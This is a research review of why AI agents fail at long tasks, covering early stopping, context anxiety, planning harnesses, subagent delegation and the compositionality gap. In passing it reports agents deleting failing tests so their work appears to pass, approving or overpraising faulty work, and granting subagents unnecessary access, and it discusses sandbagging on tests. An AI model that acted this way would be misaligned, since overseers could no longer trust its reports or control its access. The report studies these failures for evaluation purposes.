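Stopping early can make a model look less able than it is. Of the seven models tested on AutoLab, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped earliest and gained the fewest points over the full time allowed, but they gained the most per hour worked. Points come more easily at the start, so the per-hour measure favours models that stop early, but the two still ranked first and third when Zheng and colleagues compared all seven over the same early stretch.

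Many other long runs fail because time runs out while the agent is still working. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a test of long command-line tasks with a 90-minute limit, 79% of unresolved runs ended this way. Evaluators should therefore record why each run ended before blaming low effort.

### Context anxiety

Some models stop early because they seem to treat their context window as nearly full. The software company Cognition named this "context anxiety" after seeing it in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. Anthropic describes it as wrapping up work too soon when a model approaches its perceived context limit.

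Anthropic found that compaction wasn't enough to fix this in Sonnet 4.5, because the same agent carries on afterwards. Instead, it used a context reset, in which the harness clears the context window and starts a new agent with a file describing the work so far and the next steps. Resets kept Sonnet 4.5 working, but they took more time and tokens, and the new agent had only the information in the file.

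The tendency to wrap up early largely disappeared with the newer Claude Opus 4.5, so Anthropic removed the resets and let the agent work in one continuous session with automatic compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the resets had become "dead weight". Both accounts are engineers' reports without success rates, so they show that the behaviour changed but not how much of Sonnet 4.5's failure came from wrapping up early.

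Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, measured something similar in six models from 2025. They used the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 discs, which all the models had enough output allowance to solve. A panel of language models read each attempt and looked for statements that the puzzle was too long or would exceed the model's capacity. The share of failures in which the model gave up in this way varied enormously:

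| Model | Failures in which the model gave up |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42% |
| o4-mini | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5% |

The figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives some support to Lawsen's suggestion that models in the "Illusion of Thinking" experiments chose to stop. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up in few of its failures, even though it was the model that prompted the term. It may behave differently on a short puzzle than in a coding session that is actually filling its context window.

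Igbinedion and colleagues think the models give up because they misjudge how long a solution will be. When the researchers asked models afterwards how many tokens an attempt had used, the models overestimated by 24% on attempts that showed context anxiety and underestimated by 19% on the others. Accuracy was also 15 points lower on attempts that showed context anxiety, after adjusting for the model and the number of discs. But a model may express doubt because its attempt is already going badly, so this doesn't prove the doubt caused the failure.

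They tested the idea more directly by training GPT-OSS-20B on correct solutions whose reasoning contained no such statements. On puzzles with seven discs, its measured rate of context anxiety fell from 0.63 to 0.34, but its accuracy rose only from 3.3% to 6.7%, or from one to two of the 30 puzzles. Most of the attempts the model gave up on would probably have failed anyway.

The same training helped more with finding the shortest path across a small grid, raising accuracy from 3% to 30%. Training on all correct solutions, including those with anxious statements, raised it to 23%, so most of the gain came from practice with correct reasoning in general. But on the five-disc puzzle, training without anxious statements raised accuracy from 77% to 83%, while training on all correct solutions lowered it to 47%.

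Newer Claude models still stop early in some set-ups. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) gave four models a command for summarising parts of their own record and warned them when the context window was nearly full. With a 64K-token window, Claude Opus 5.5 usually submitted an answer when warned, while GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro usually summarised their records and kept working. A real limit was approaching, so answering wasn't necessarily a mistake, and Opus may not have learned to use the command. But in research tasks with small windows, Opus scored lower than it did when the harness compacted the record for it.

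Other models summarized too early. When Devoto and colleagues removed an instruction to wait until the context window was 85% full, Kimi K3 typically made its first summary when a 128K-token window was only 29% full. With windows of 128K tokens or more, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about eight points lower than when the harness managed the record.

### Other explanations for low effort

An agent that does too little may be applying a general habit of saving effort, learned in training, to a task that needs more work. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may train models to answer briefly and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block many times. Devoto and colleagues make a similar suggestion about Kimi K3, whose training penalised overly long runs.

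The product's settings can have the same effect. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because the interface seemed to freeze while the model was thinking, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). On April 16, it added an instruction to be less wordy. It removed the instruction four days later, after finding that, combined with other prompt changes, it made the model's code worse. The models hadn't changed. If an evaluator had tested the sales agent's steps in February and the whole job in March, the effect of the new default could have looked like a failure to chain the steps.

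Agents may also stop because they wrongly judge the work to be complete, as the final messages on AutoLab suggest. Anthropic reports that agents tend to praise their own work even when a person can see that it is mediocre. A separate Claude agent that Anthropic used as a checker sometimes found real faults, decided they didn't matter and approved the work. An agent with this problem might work as long as asked and still hand in a faulty report, so it needs better checks, which are part of self-orchestration.

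Some early stops are less likely to be due to a full context window. In *SkillHorizon*, GPT-5.6 Sol abandoned the 81-page documentation task before the harness had compacted any of its context.

### More reasoning doesn't always help

If low effort were the main problem, we might expect agents to do better when they reason longer before acting. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) compared lower and higher reasoning settings in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. The higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them. The paper's summary describes this as higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", but the 21 include ties.

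The result is weak evidence that extra reasoning hurts performance. If the setting made no difference, at least 21 of 36 comparisons would favour the lower setting about one time in five by chance, ignoring ties. The result does show that raising the setting did not reliably improve performance for these models, which date from 2025. The Claude models were tested with no reasoning and with an allowance of 4,096 tokens, which is far less than the hundreds of thousands of tokens an agent may use in one run.

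A reasoning setting also controls only how much an agent thinks, and an agent can think for a long time about one measurement without ever taking another. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark, in runs where they explicitly checked their results. Agents may find it easier to check work that is already going well, so the checking may not account for all of this difference.

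### Not trying or not being able

The clearest sign that an agent wasn't trying is that it succeeds when made to do more work without being given new information or skills. The step-by-step version of the block test comes close to this. When the researchers asked for each height in turn, the Gemini models measured well in a long context. Asking this way also gave them a little of the plan, but the logs suggest that they didn't need to be told to measure first.

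An evaluator could try something similar with the sales agent. When the agent reports that it has finished, the harness could save the agent's state and reply that plenty of time remains and it should carry on. If the agent then finds the cancelled orders and corrects the totals, it already had the ability. If it succeeds only after a message that names the cancelled orders, it could do the step but hadn't noticed that it was missing, which suggests poor planning or checking. If it fails even then, low effort probably isn't the cause. The agent may lack an ability, or something in its long record may be getting in the way.

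Even a neutral request to continue hints that the work isn't finished, so the evaluator should also send it after correct runs and count how often the agent spoils a good report. Extra time also gives the agent more chances to succeed by luck, so a fair comparison would give a fresh run the same amount of time. Zheng and colleagues couldn't make this comparison from recorded runs. They cite another benchmark, Infrathon, whose researchers pushed agents to continue after the agents had declared a task complete. Scores rose by 7–25%, but in only three runs, which the researchers had selected.

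Counting the agent's actions also helps. If it runs three checks on the refunds when that step is tested separately but none in the full job, the harness can require three there too. An improvement would point to low effort. If the agent already runs as many checks in the full job and still does worse, something else is the cause.

None of these tests can rule out deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging. A model might work for the full time and run every check but still hand in a wrong answer on purpose, perhaps because it has recognised a test. If it also did badly on the separate steps, its goal-directedness ratio would look normal. The studies described here didn't test for sandbagging, and ordinary early stopping is not evidence of it. To test for it, an evaluator would have to keep the task and time limit the same while varying the model's reasons for doing badly,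 for example by changing what it reads about how people will use its score.

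## Planning, tracking and checking one's own work

An agent can organise a job badly even when it works hard and has plenty of room in its context window. Organising the job, or self-orchestration, has six parts, which the evaluator handles when each step is tested separately.

| Part | How it can fail in the sales report |
|---|---|
| Decomposing the task | The agent never lists subtracting refunds as a step, so its totals are too high. |
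| Ordering the steps | It compares October with September before subtracting October's refunds, and flags the wrong regions. |
| Carrying results forward | It saves the table without cancelled orders under a new name, then totals the old table. |
| Noticing failure | A tenth of the orders match no customer account and drop out of the totals, but it never counts the orders before and after. |
| Revising the plan | It discovers that most refunds carry a customer number and no order number. It keeps to its plan of matching by order and misses most of them. |
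| Deciding that the work is complete | It saves a summary without the chart and reports that the job is done. |

The agent has the skill it needs in every row. It can subtract refunds, count orders and draw a chart when asked to.

### Looking only one step ahead

One theory is that agents plan badly because they pick whatever action looks best at the moment. The sales agent might use a table of ready-made monthly totals because it seems to save two steps. At step 4 it would discover that it can't match refunds to individual orders because the table contains only totals.

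Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, tested this theory on questions about knowledge graphs, which are networks of linked facts. To find where the director of a certain film was born, an agent follows one link from the film to the director and another from the director to a birthplace. The researchers gave the agent a part of the graph that was certain to contain a route to the answer, so a failure had to come from the agent's choices. They compared four ways of choosing the next link:

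- Single step takes the link that scores best now.
- Beam search keeps several partial routes, but still ranks them by how good each link looked when the agent chose it.
- Lookahead tries each option a short way forward before choosing.
- FLARE, the researchers' own method, simulates routes three links deep and has a language model compare whole routes. It uses the results to re-rate the first link of each route, takes one step, and then plans again.

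The researchers also built traps, which are links that look best at first but lead away from the answer. The last row of the results table is an average over four models and two agent frameworks on CWQ, the hardest of three question sets.

| | Single step | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a trap at the first step | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Average step of the first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
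| Recovered after the first error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |
| Correct answers on CWQ | 59.8% | 63.3% | 66.5% | 71.8% |

The strategies performed about equally well when the researchers forced a correct first step, and all of them failed when the researchers forced them into a trap. Even FLARE recovered from fewer than a third of its first errors, so most of its advantage came from making its first error later or avoiding errors altogether. Because the traps were artificial, the first row doesn't show how often agents meet such choices in ordinary work.

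Better scoring of single steps isn't enough. Suppose action A looks slightly better than action B, but A leads to nothing and B leads to a reward. An agent that ranks actions only by how good they look at the moment will choose A and get nothing, however large B's reward is. Keeping the ten best-looking actions doesn't solve the problem, because ten useless actions could all look better than B. In this case, the agent would choose B if it checked what each action leads to.

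The argument applies only to agents that choose this way. The experiments used Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o models from 2024, whereas a model that reasons at length before acting can consider the consequences first. One of the study's results suggests that this helps. On the simulated household tasks of ALFWorld, adding FLARE raised a standard step-by-step agent's success rate from 61.3% to 77.8%. An agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4% without any outside search, so training can apparently supply much of what FLARE adds.

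Planning ahead can also save tokens. The survey by Chen and colleagues describes an experiment on well-defined data tasks in which agents wrote a full plan at the start and changed it only when necessary. They were as accurate as agents that reasoned afresh before every action, and used between a third and a half as many tokens.

### A feature list and a progress file

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) describes similar trouble when Claude Opus 4.5 worked in a loop on requests to build whole applications, such as "build a clone of claude.ai". The agent tended to attempt everything at once and run out of context halfway through a feature. In the next session, it had to guess what the unfinished code was for. Later in a project, it would start a new session, see that much of the application existed and declare the job done.

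The remedy was to put the organisation into files. In the first session, an "initializer" agent expanded the request into a list of more than 200 features, all marked as failing. It also wrote a script for starting the application and a progress file for recording what each session had done. A write-up of a talk by two Anthropic engineers, AI Engineer's *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (2026), sets out what every later session did:

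1. Read the progress file, start the application and check that it still works.
2. Choose one feature that is still marked as failing.
3. Build the feature and try it out in a browser.
4. If it works, save the code and mark the feature as passing.
5. If any features are left, hand over to a new session with an empty context window.

The agent can see from the list what the parts of the job are and when it has finished, and it can use the progress file to look up results from earlier sessions. A similar list for the sales report might include "the October table contains no cancelled orders" and "the summary has a chart", each marked as failing until the agent has checked it.

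Agents can also cheat on such a list. Osmani (2026), in *Long-running Agents*, notes that they often delete failing tests so that the work appears to pass, so Anthropic's instructions forbade removing or editing tests. Another weakness, according to one of the speakers, is that a list of hundreds of features could commit later sessions to a bad design decision made at the start. Anthropic published no success rates for this harness, so the size of its effect is unknown.

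### Planner, generator and evaluator

In March 2026, Anthropic described a harness that divided the work of building an application among three agents. A planner turned a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. The planner left out technical details because an error in them would have affected everything built later. A generator wrote the application in stages called sprints. An evaluator then opened the application in a browser, clicked through it as a user would and sent back a list of faults.

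Before each sprint, the generator proposed what it would build and how to test it, and the evaluator objected until they agreed. The agreement for one sprint, on a level editor, had 27 criteria. If the work fell below a set threshold on any of the evaluator's grading criteria, the sprint failed and the generator had to fix the work.

Anthropic asked this harness and a single agent, both using Claude Opus 4.5, to build a program for making simple video games. According to notes by the blogger yx-yan, the single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the harness took six hours and cost $200. The single agent's program looked finished, but its central feature didn't work. Characters appeared on the screen but didn't respond to the controls. The harness produced a playable game, though one level had a wall too high to jump over.

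The comparison used one run of each kind, and the harness run cost 22 times as much. The same budget would have paid for 22 attempts by the single agent, and one of them might have worked. But someone would still have had to find it, since the broken program looked fine until a person tried to play. Even the evaluator was bad at this at first because, as described earlier, it was too lenient. An engineer had to repeatedly read its logs, find where its judgement was wrong and rewrite its instructions.

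### Parts that newer models no longer need

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the same engineer tried to simplify the harness. Cutting many parts at once gave worse results and made it unclear which parts had mattered, so the engineer removed them one at a time.

| Part of the harness | Problem it addressed | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Context resets | Context anxiety | Dropped with Opus 4.5 |
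| Sprints | Losing track during a long build | Dropped with Opus 4.6 |
| Evaluation after each sprint | Faults that later work builds on | Moved to the end of the build |
| Planner | Building too small an application | Kept |
| Evaluator | Accepting incomplete work | Kept for difficult tasks |
| Shared files | Passing information between agents | Kept |

The simpler harness built a music-production program in about four hours for $124. Its generator worked for more than two hours without the job being divided into sprints, but it left parts unfinished. The evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline. In the next round, it found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything.

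Opus 4.6 could therefore keep a long build in order without help, but it didn't reliably notice when a feature looked real and didn't work. Anthropic found that the evaluator was worth paying for only when a task was at the edge of the model's ability, not when the model could already do it well. The evaluator also couldn't judge how the program's songs sounded, because Claude can't hear music, and people who listened to them thought they were poor.

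### Holding an agent to a plan

Anthropic's comparisons involve few runs and change several things at once. Other researchers have measured more directly how the same model does with and without outside help.

A model usually writes a plan and then acts one step at a time, so it can depart from the plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) has the model choose one of four kinds of plan: a predefined series of steps, a sequence, a hierarchy of goals or a search through options. Each kind has its own executor, a program that runs the agent as the plan requires. This raised success from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld, and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs.

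Failure to follow through on plans was clearly a large part of the problem on ALFWorld and a much smaller part on the repairs. The kind of plan that worked best also differed between the two, and between models on the same benchmark. An executor can't help an agent that has picked the wrong kind of plan, and the study leaves open how to choose the right one.

*Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) tested web-browsing agents with a separate planning stage on 158 tasks that no agent had ever solved without one. The agents solved 45 of them, but this is weaker evidence for planning than it looks. The study tried several kinds of planning, five times each, and counted a task as solved if any of these runs succeeded. Some of the earlier failures were bad luck, so agents would have solved some of the tasks in the new attempts even without planning. A fairer comparison would have given the agents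 without planning the same number of new attempts.

### Models that manage other agents

Many harnesses now let an agent create subagents and give each one part of the job. Each subagent has its own context window and returns only a short result, so the main agent's window fills up more slowly. The main agent then has to organise the subagents' work as well as its own.

Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MS-Eval*, tested whether subagents help by running eight models with and without them on 166 office and research tasks. With subagents, most of the open-weight models did better and needed fewer steps, but cost more. The two closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, cost more and did worse. Only Kimi K3 improved on success, speed and cost. Forcing the agent to plan its delegation first made it delegate too often.

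Ding and colleagues also wrote a reference plan for each task, showing which parts to delegate and when. Their overall index multiplies how closely a model's delegation matches this plan by how much the model gains over working alone. A model that matched the plan perfectly but gained nothing would score 50%. GLM-5.3 scored highest, at 24.6%. The reference plans favour as much parallel work as possible, so a model could depart from them and still divide the job sensibly. Even so, a score this low suggests that models often delegate the wrong things.

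Information can also get lost when one agent delegates work to another. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent gain in accuracy when models answered questions by delegating searches. Delegation did most harm when the answer depended on events after the main model's training data ended. The same model did much better when it used the search tool itself. The main agent sometimes distorted the question when passing it on, and the agents failed to preserve or use what others had found. In the sales report, the main agent might ask a subagent for "October orders" without mentioning the cancelled ones.

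*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested the skill of managing subagents almost in isolation. The main agent saw only part of the task and couldn't use tools or answer the question itself, so it had to work through subagents. Of the ten models tested, GPT-5.4 had the highest average score over eight kinds of task, 50.5 out of 100, and the weakest model scored 25.2. GPT-5.4 scored only about 10 on two of the tasks, finding the cause of a system failure and exploring an unknown map. Across models, a language model judge gave lower ratings for combining the subagents' results than for dividing up the task or assigning the parts.

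One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, averaged 23.8 when it worked alone and 33.1 when it managed a team. Its score rose most, from 16.1 to 40.4, on questions about large collections of documents. These collections averaged more than 200,000 tokens, so dividing them up also reduced how much text had to fit in one context window. Haiku did worse as a manager on two tasks, downloading batches of files and finding the cause of a failure. Its subagents could run on other models, so not all of the gain came from better organisation. Still, the team's average was higher than that of any model in the pool working alone.

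Managers also have to decide what each subagent can access. In *ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026), none of 12 models exceeded 50% precision when granting access to parts of a workspace, so at least half of the access they gave was unnecessary. A company might accept a slower agent team but not one that gives subagents unnecessary access to customer accounts.

How a team of agents is organized also matters. Osmani describes three designs tried by Cursor, which makes coding software. In the first, agents with equal status shared files and locked them during use, but they became slow and avoided large changes. The second removed the locks, which made the agents faster but didn't improve their coordination. Cursor settled on the third, in which planners explore the code and set tasks, workers each do one task without consulting the others, and judges decide when a round is finished.

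### Ten thousand agents on one proof

Agent teams can complete very long tasks. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a team of about 10,000 agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce unlimited speeds in a finite time, starting from a fluid at rest with a smooth force acting on it. The agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agent started. They sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. An OpenAI researcher estimated the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

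Nobody had divided the proof into steps beforehand, as people had for the million-move Towers of Hanoi run. But people made many of the larger decisions:

- They chose the problem, after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems.
- They gave different versions of it to different groups, some trying to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others that it can break down.
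- They noticed that nearly 100 agents had solved a related problem, the Euler equations without an outside force, in about 50 hours. They then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution.
- They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used OpenAI's Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on in new prompts. The group that found the proof had received such guidance.

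Of the six parts, people did some of the decomposing, some of the carrying forward and much of the revising. The agents did the mathematics and whatever coordination went on inside each group. OpenAI doesn't explain how 10,000 agents shared out the work, so it is unclear how much of this they organised themselves. The mathematical approach also came from people. Quanta Magazine reports that the proof relied heavily on a method developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which builds the breakdown from an infinite series of layers.

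Mathematics suits this way of working better than most office jobs. A computer can check whether a proof is complete, so a premature claim of success does little harm. And if thousands of agents try different ideas, only one line of work has to succeed. A finance team that received 50 different sales reports couldn't find the right one with a check like this. The result shows that agents can chain together a huge amount of difficult work when people steer them, but we can't judge from one success how often such an effort would succeed.

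### Is orchestration an ability or an engineering detail?

Some evidence suggests that poor orchestration is a fault in the software around the model. A matching executor nearly doubled success on ALFWorld without changing the model. Gao and colleagues improved their managers just by collecting lessons from earlier runs and adding them to the prompt. This software can also be very simple. Osmani describes the "Ralph loop", a short script that picks the next unfinished task from a list, calls the agent, runs the tests, records the result and starts again. If a few lines of ordinary code can keep track of a job, a model's failure to do so is easy to fix.

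Other evidence suggests that models differ in how well they orchestrate. The sprints became unnecessary because of a better model, not better software. In *MS-Eval*, the same harness helped some models and made others worse. Training can also improve orchestration. *SearchSwarm* (2026) trained a model specifically to delegate parts of long research tasks and reports the best results among models of its size.

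Anthropic's game-making experiment shows why it's hard to choose between these views. The planner, the generator and the evaluator all ran on Claude Opus 4.5. The model could write a detailed specification and, after an engineer had corrected its instructions, find serious faults in a program. Working alone, it still delivered a game that nobody could play. It had both abilities but didn't reliably use them, and either a harness or training can make it do so.

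The engineering view is most convincing when the help is general. If an agent succeeds with only an instruction to list the requirements and check each one before finishing, it has worked out the steps of the sales report itself. If it succeeds only after a person has listed the six steps in order, that person has done the planning and will have to do it again for the next kind of report. Much of the published help falls between these cases. The evaluator in Anthropic's harness was written for web applications in general, but it needed rounds of human correction before its judgements were useful, and a team that wanted one for financial reports would have to repeat much of that work.

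## Combining skills that were trained separately

A harness that puts the steps in the right order helps only if the model can join them. Some researchers argue that a model has to learn to join skills in addition to learning the skills themselves. On this view, the sales agent may have learned to match orders to customers and to subtract refunds, but had too little practice at subtracting refunds from a table it had just matched.

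### The compositionality gap

The simplest evidence comes from two-part questions, such as "In what year was the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* born?" A model has to recall that John Boyne wrote the book, and then that he was born in 1971. Researchers call the intermediate answer, here John Boyne, the bridge.

In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues found that GPT-3 models often got two-part questions wrong even when they answered both parts correctly separately. They called the share of questions a model gets wrong, out of those whose parts it answers correctly, the compositionality gap. Suppose a model answers both parts correctly for 60 of 100 questions. If it answers only 36 of those 60 correctly when asked the whole question, the gap is 24 out of 60, or 40%. The other 40 questions don't count, because the model may not know the facts.

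*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) found that the gap persisted in later models. It fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% in the largest, but didn't improve between 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Written reasoning helped more. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, had a gap of 18%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. DeepSeek's reasoning model had a gap of 31%, compared with 41% for its ordinary one.

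A model may also get a part right once by luck. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, therefore counted a question only if the model consistently knew each fact when asked in several wordings. Skipping this check would have raised the failure rates by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points. Even with the check, three models that knew the facts similarly well failed to compare two dates in 0%, 12% and 47% of cases. Each model had only about 20 questions, but the difference between 0% and 47% is too large to put down to chance.

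Newer models can combine some facts without writing out intermediate steps. In *Recent LLMs Can Do 2-Hop and 3-Hop Latent No-CoT Reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) had models immediately answer questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. GPT-4 got 9.7% of two-part questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31% and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. On three-part questions Gemini 3 Pro got 34%, and no model did much better than chance on four-part ones. These scores include questions where the model didn't know one of the facts, so they understate how well the models combine facts they do know.

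Gemini's scores come from prompts that included the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. Adding them raised its score from 46% to 60% on two-part questions and from 18% to 34% on three-part ones. The added numbers contain no information, but they let the model do more computation before it has to answer.

Small models still do badly on two-part questions. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with fewer than two billion parameters on 20 such questions. Each model could answer nearly every part separately but only 11 to 14 of the full questions. When they failed, they typically gave the answer to the first part, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

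### Why knowing both facts isn't enough

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one below. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small eight-layer model on 40,000 artificial facts to see where combining facts goes wrong. The model saw every fact alone and all but 5% of them in pairs as well.

The model learned to answer new two-part questions if the second fact had appeared in pairs during training, even when the first had not. It almost always failed if it had seen the second fact only on its own.

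Zhang and colleagues attribute this to which layers of the model look up facts. In a two-part question, the lower layers find the bridge, and the upper layers then have to look up the second fact. But when a fact appears alone in training, the lower layers do all the looking up, and the upper layers learn only to pass the answer on. The second fact is therefore stored in the lower layers, where the model can't retrieve it after finding the bridge.

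The researchers then ran the input through the same layers twice, so that the bridge re-entered at the first layer. Accuracy rose from near chance to 97% when the model had seen the second fact only on its own, and to 84% when it had seen both facts only on their own. Writing the bridge down should help for the same reason, since it then goes through every layer again.

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found an even stricter dependence on training. They invented 100,000 people and gave each one attributes such as a birthday, a workplace and a friend. Their models correctly answered 97% of questions about single facts, but only about 1% of questions that required combining facts, such as when someone's friend was born. Adding training examples that combined facts about some of the people raised accuracy on new questions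 about those people to as much as 76%. Accuracy for everyone else stayed at 1–2%. The models had apparently learned associations about particular people rather than a general method for combining facts.

These models had at most 774 million parameters, and much larger ones may not depend so strictly on exposure. Greenblatt chose facts that are unlikely to appear together in training data, and Gemini 3 Pro still combined many of them. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) found the first signs of the ability only in its largest training runs, with eight billion parameters and a trillion tokens of text. Even there, the best models scored about 50% on a question where guessing would give 33%, and 500 tokens of background text removed most of that advantage.

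A correct answer doesn't always depend on the individual steps, either. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the intermediate answer inside a Llama model when it answered correctly. They could detect the English opposite when the task was to find a word's opposite and translate it into Spanish, but they found no trace of the director when the task was to give the birth year of a film's director. The model seemed to go straight from the film to the year, so a separate test of whether it can name the director would measure a skill it doesn't use here.

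### Training on parts or on whole tasks

If exposure matters, training a model on single skills should prepare it poorly for tasks that combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, published in September 2026, tested this on data structures such as lists and trees. In a single-skill problem, the model makes one change. Given the list 1, 2, 3, it might insert a 4 before the last number and answer 1, 2, 4, 3. In a combined problem, it makes several changes in a row. For example, it might insert the 4, then delete the first number and insert a 5 after the 2, which gives 2, 5, 4, 3.

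The researchers trained one copy of a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on single changes and another on combined problems. Each copy trained for 30 rounds of 128 problems and earned a reward only for a correct final answer. The training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and the test problems had lengths of up to 30. For combined problems, the length is also the number of changes.

Training on single changes made the model better at single changes but only marginally better at long series of insertions. This training gave little or no gain on series that mixed insertions and deletions, and the same was true of two other models. Training on combined problems clearly improved performance on those problems, and it worked about as well for single changes as training on single changes alone.

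Both copies had the same number of rounds, but a combined problem contains at least five changes, so the second copy also had much more practice at the individual skills. In the hardest test, the model had to build a tree by working on separate branches and then merging them. The extra practice can't explain the results there, because both copies were almost perfect at the separate skills. On the whole task, the accuracy of the copy trained on single skills quickly fell to nearly zero as the input grew. The other copy did much better, though its accuracy also dropped sharply.

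The paper gives a mathematical reason why high scores on single skills guarantee so little:

failure rate on the whole task ≤ C × error rate on single skills

C is calculated by taking each kind of situation the whole task can produce and dividing the average number of times it comes up in one whole task by its share of the single-skill examples. C is the largest of these ratios. If the examples match the whole task perfectly, C equals the number of steps, and the formula describes ordinary compounding error. But C can be far larger. For example, the sales agent might always fail when two refunds share an order number. If this occurs in one of every 1,000 single-skill examples, the agent scores 99.9% on them. But if every monthly report contains one such pair, C is 1,000 and the agent gets every report wrong.

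Yu and colleagues measured how far training on combinations carries over to longer ones. They used reinforcement learning to train a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on questions that combine several historical dates. The table shows how often the model failed even though it had learned all the facts.

| Questions used in training | Two facts | Four facts | Six facts | Eight facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
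| None | 12.0% | 69.8% | 78.9% | 81.1% |
| Two and four facts | 4.2% | 24.5% | 59.5% | 74.2% |
| Two, four and six facts (longer training) | 0.0% | 8.5% | 27.9% | 71.9% |
| Two, four, six and eight facts (longer training) | 0.0% | 7.8% | 20.6% | 36.0% |

The model's knowledge of the individual facts barely changed, so it had become better at combining them. But the improvement was mostly limited to questions of the lengths it had practised. Training on questions that combined up to six facts made little difference to its performance on questions that combined eight.

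Other work suggests that a model that has learned separate skills needs only a little practice combining them. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that less than 10% of its combined examples were enough for a model that had first learned the single skills to start combining them. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which models learned individual functions, and reinforcement learning then helped them combine functions in ways they had not seen. Single-skill training is therefore useful, but it seems to need some combined practice as well.

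### The chess-notation experiment

*Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (Kim, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extreme result. It uses two ways of writing a chess position: FEN, which is a single line of letters and digits, and a plain-text picture of the board with eight rows. The model Qwen3-8B handles the picture much better, and when it has to choose a move from a FEN line, it often draws the board first.

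The researchers turned this habit into a procedure for updating a position after a move. The model converts the line into a picture, makes the move on the picture and converts the picture back into a line. A model trained on the whole procedure got 91.2% of positions exactly right. A model trained on each of the three parts, but never on the whole, got 0.3%. When the examples for the three parts came from different positions, the figure was 0.4%.

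The model trained on the parts nearly always answered in the right format, and on average it got about 64% of the board's rows right. Returning the original position unchanged would have scored at least 75%, because a chess move changes at most two of the eight rows.

Kim and colleagues don't report how well this model did each part alone, so we can't multiply those success rates to get a product baseline. But the product would be 0.3% only if the three rates had a geometric mean of about 14%, and a model trained only on making moves on the picture got 93.4% of them right. Weak parts therefore probably don't explain all of the failure.

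After training on many thousands of examples of three fixed exercises, the model may also have become less flexible and treated every request as one of them. The researchers limit their conclusion to models of this size. An engineer could also get around the problem with a short program that calls the model three times and passes each result to the next call. If the model can do each step, this should work without training on the whole procedure.

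### How much of this applies to agents

An agent can do what that program does. For the film-and-song request described earlier, it can read the title in one result and put it into the next query. It doesn't have to join the two facts in a single pass through its layers, so its score on two-part questions answered without reasoning is a poor predictor of how well it will handle such requests.

Writing out the reasoning removes much of the gap. When Yu and colleagues let Qwen3-8B reason at length, rather than in at most four sentences, it corrected 23 of the 32 failures they rechecked. It still failed on 19–29% of questions with four to eight facts, and on about half of those asking which events came after a given one.

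The agent also has to split the problem without being told to. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (Meng, Mohammed and Monz, 2026) tested the model Gemma-3-27B on questions that each required information from two supplied documents. For up to 18% of the questions it got wrong, the model could answer both sub-questions correctly. Asking it to think step by step helped only somewhat. Giving it the sub-questions raised its average score on these cases from 7 to 40 out of 100, but whoever writes the sub-questions has done part of the planning.

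A model may also combine skills within a single action. The sales agent might write one query that selects October's orders, excludes cancelled ones and matches the rest to customers. It could instead use three queries and check each result, but it doesn't have to. A model that can reliably handle more requirements in one action needs fewer actions.

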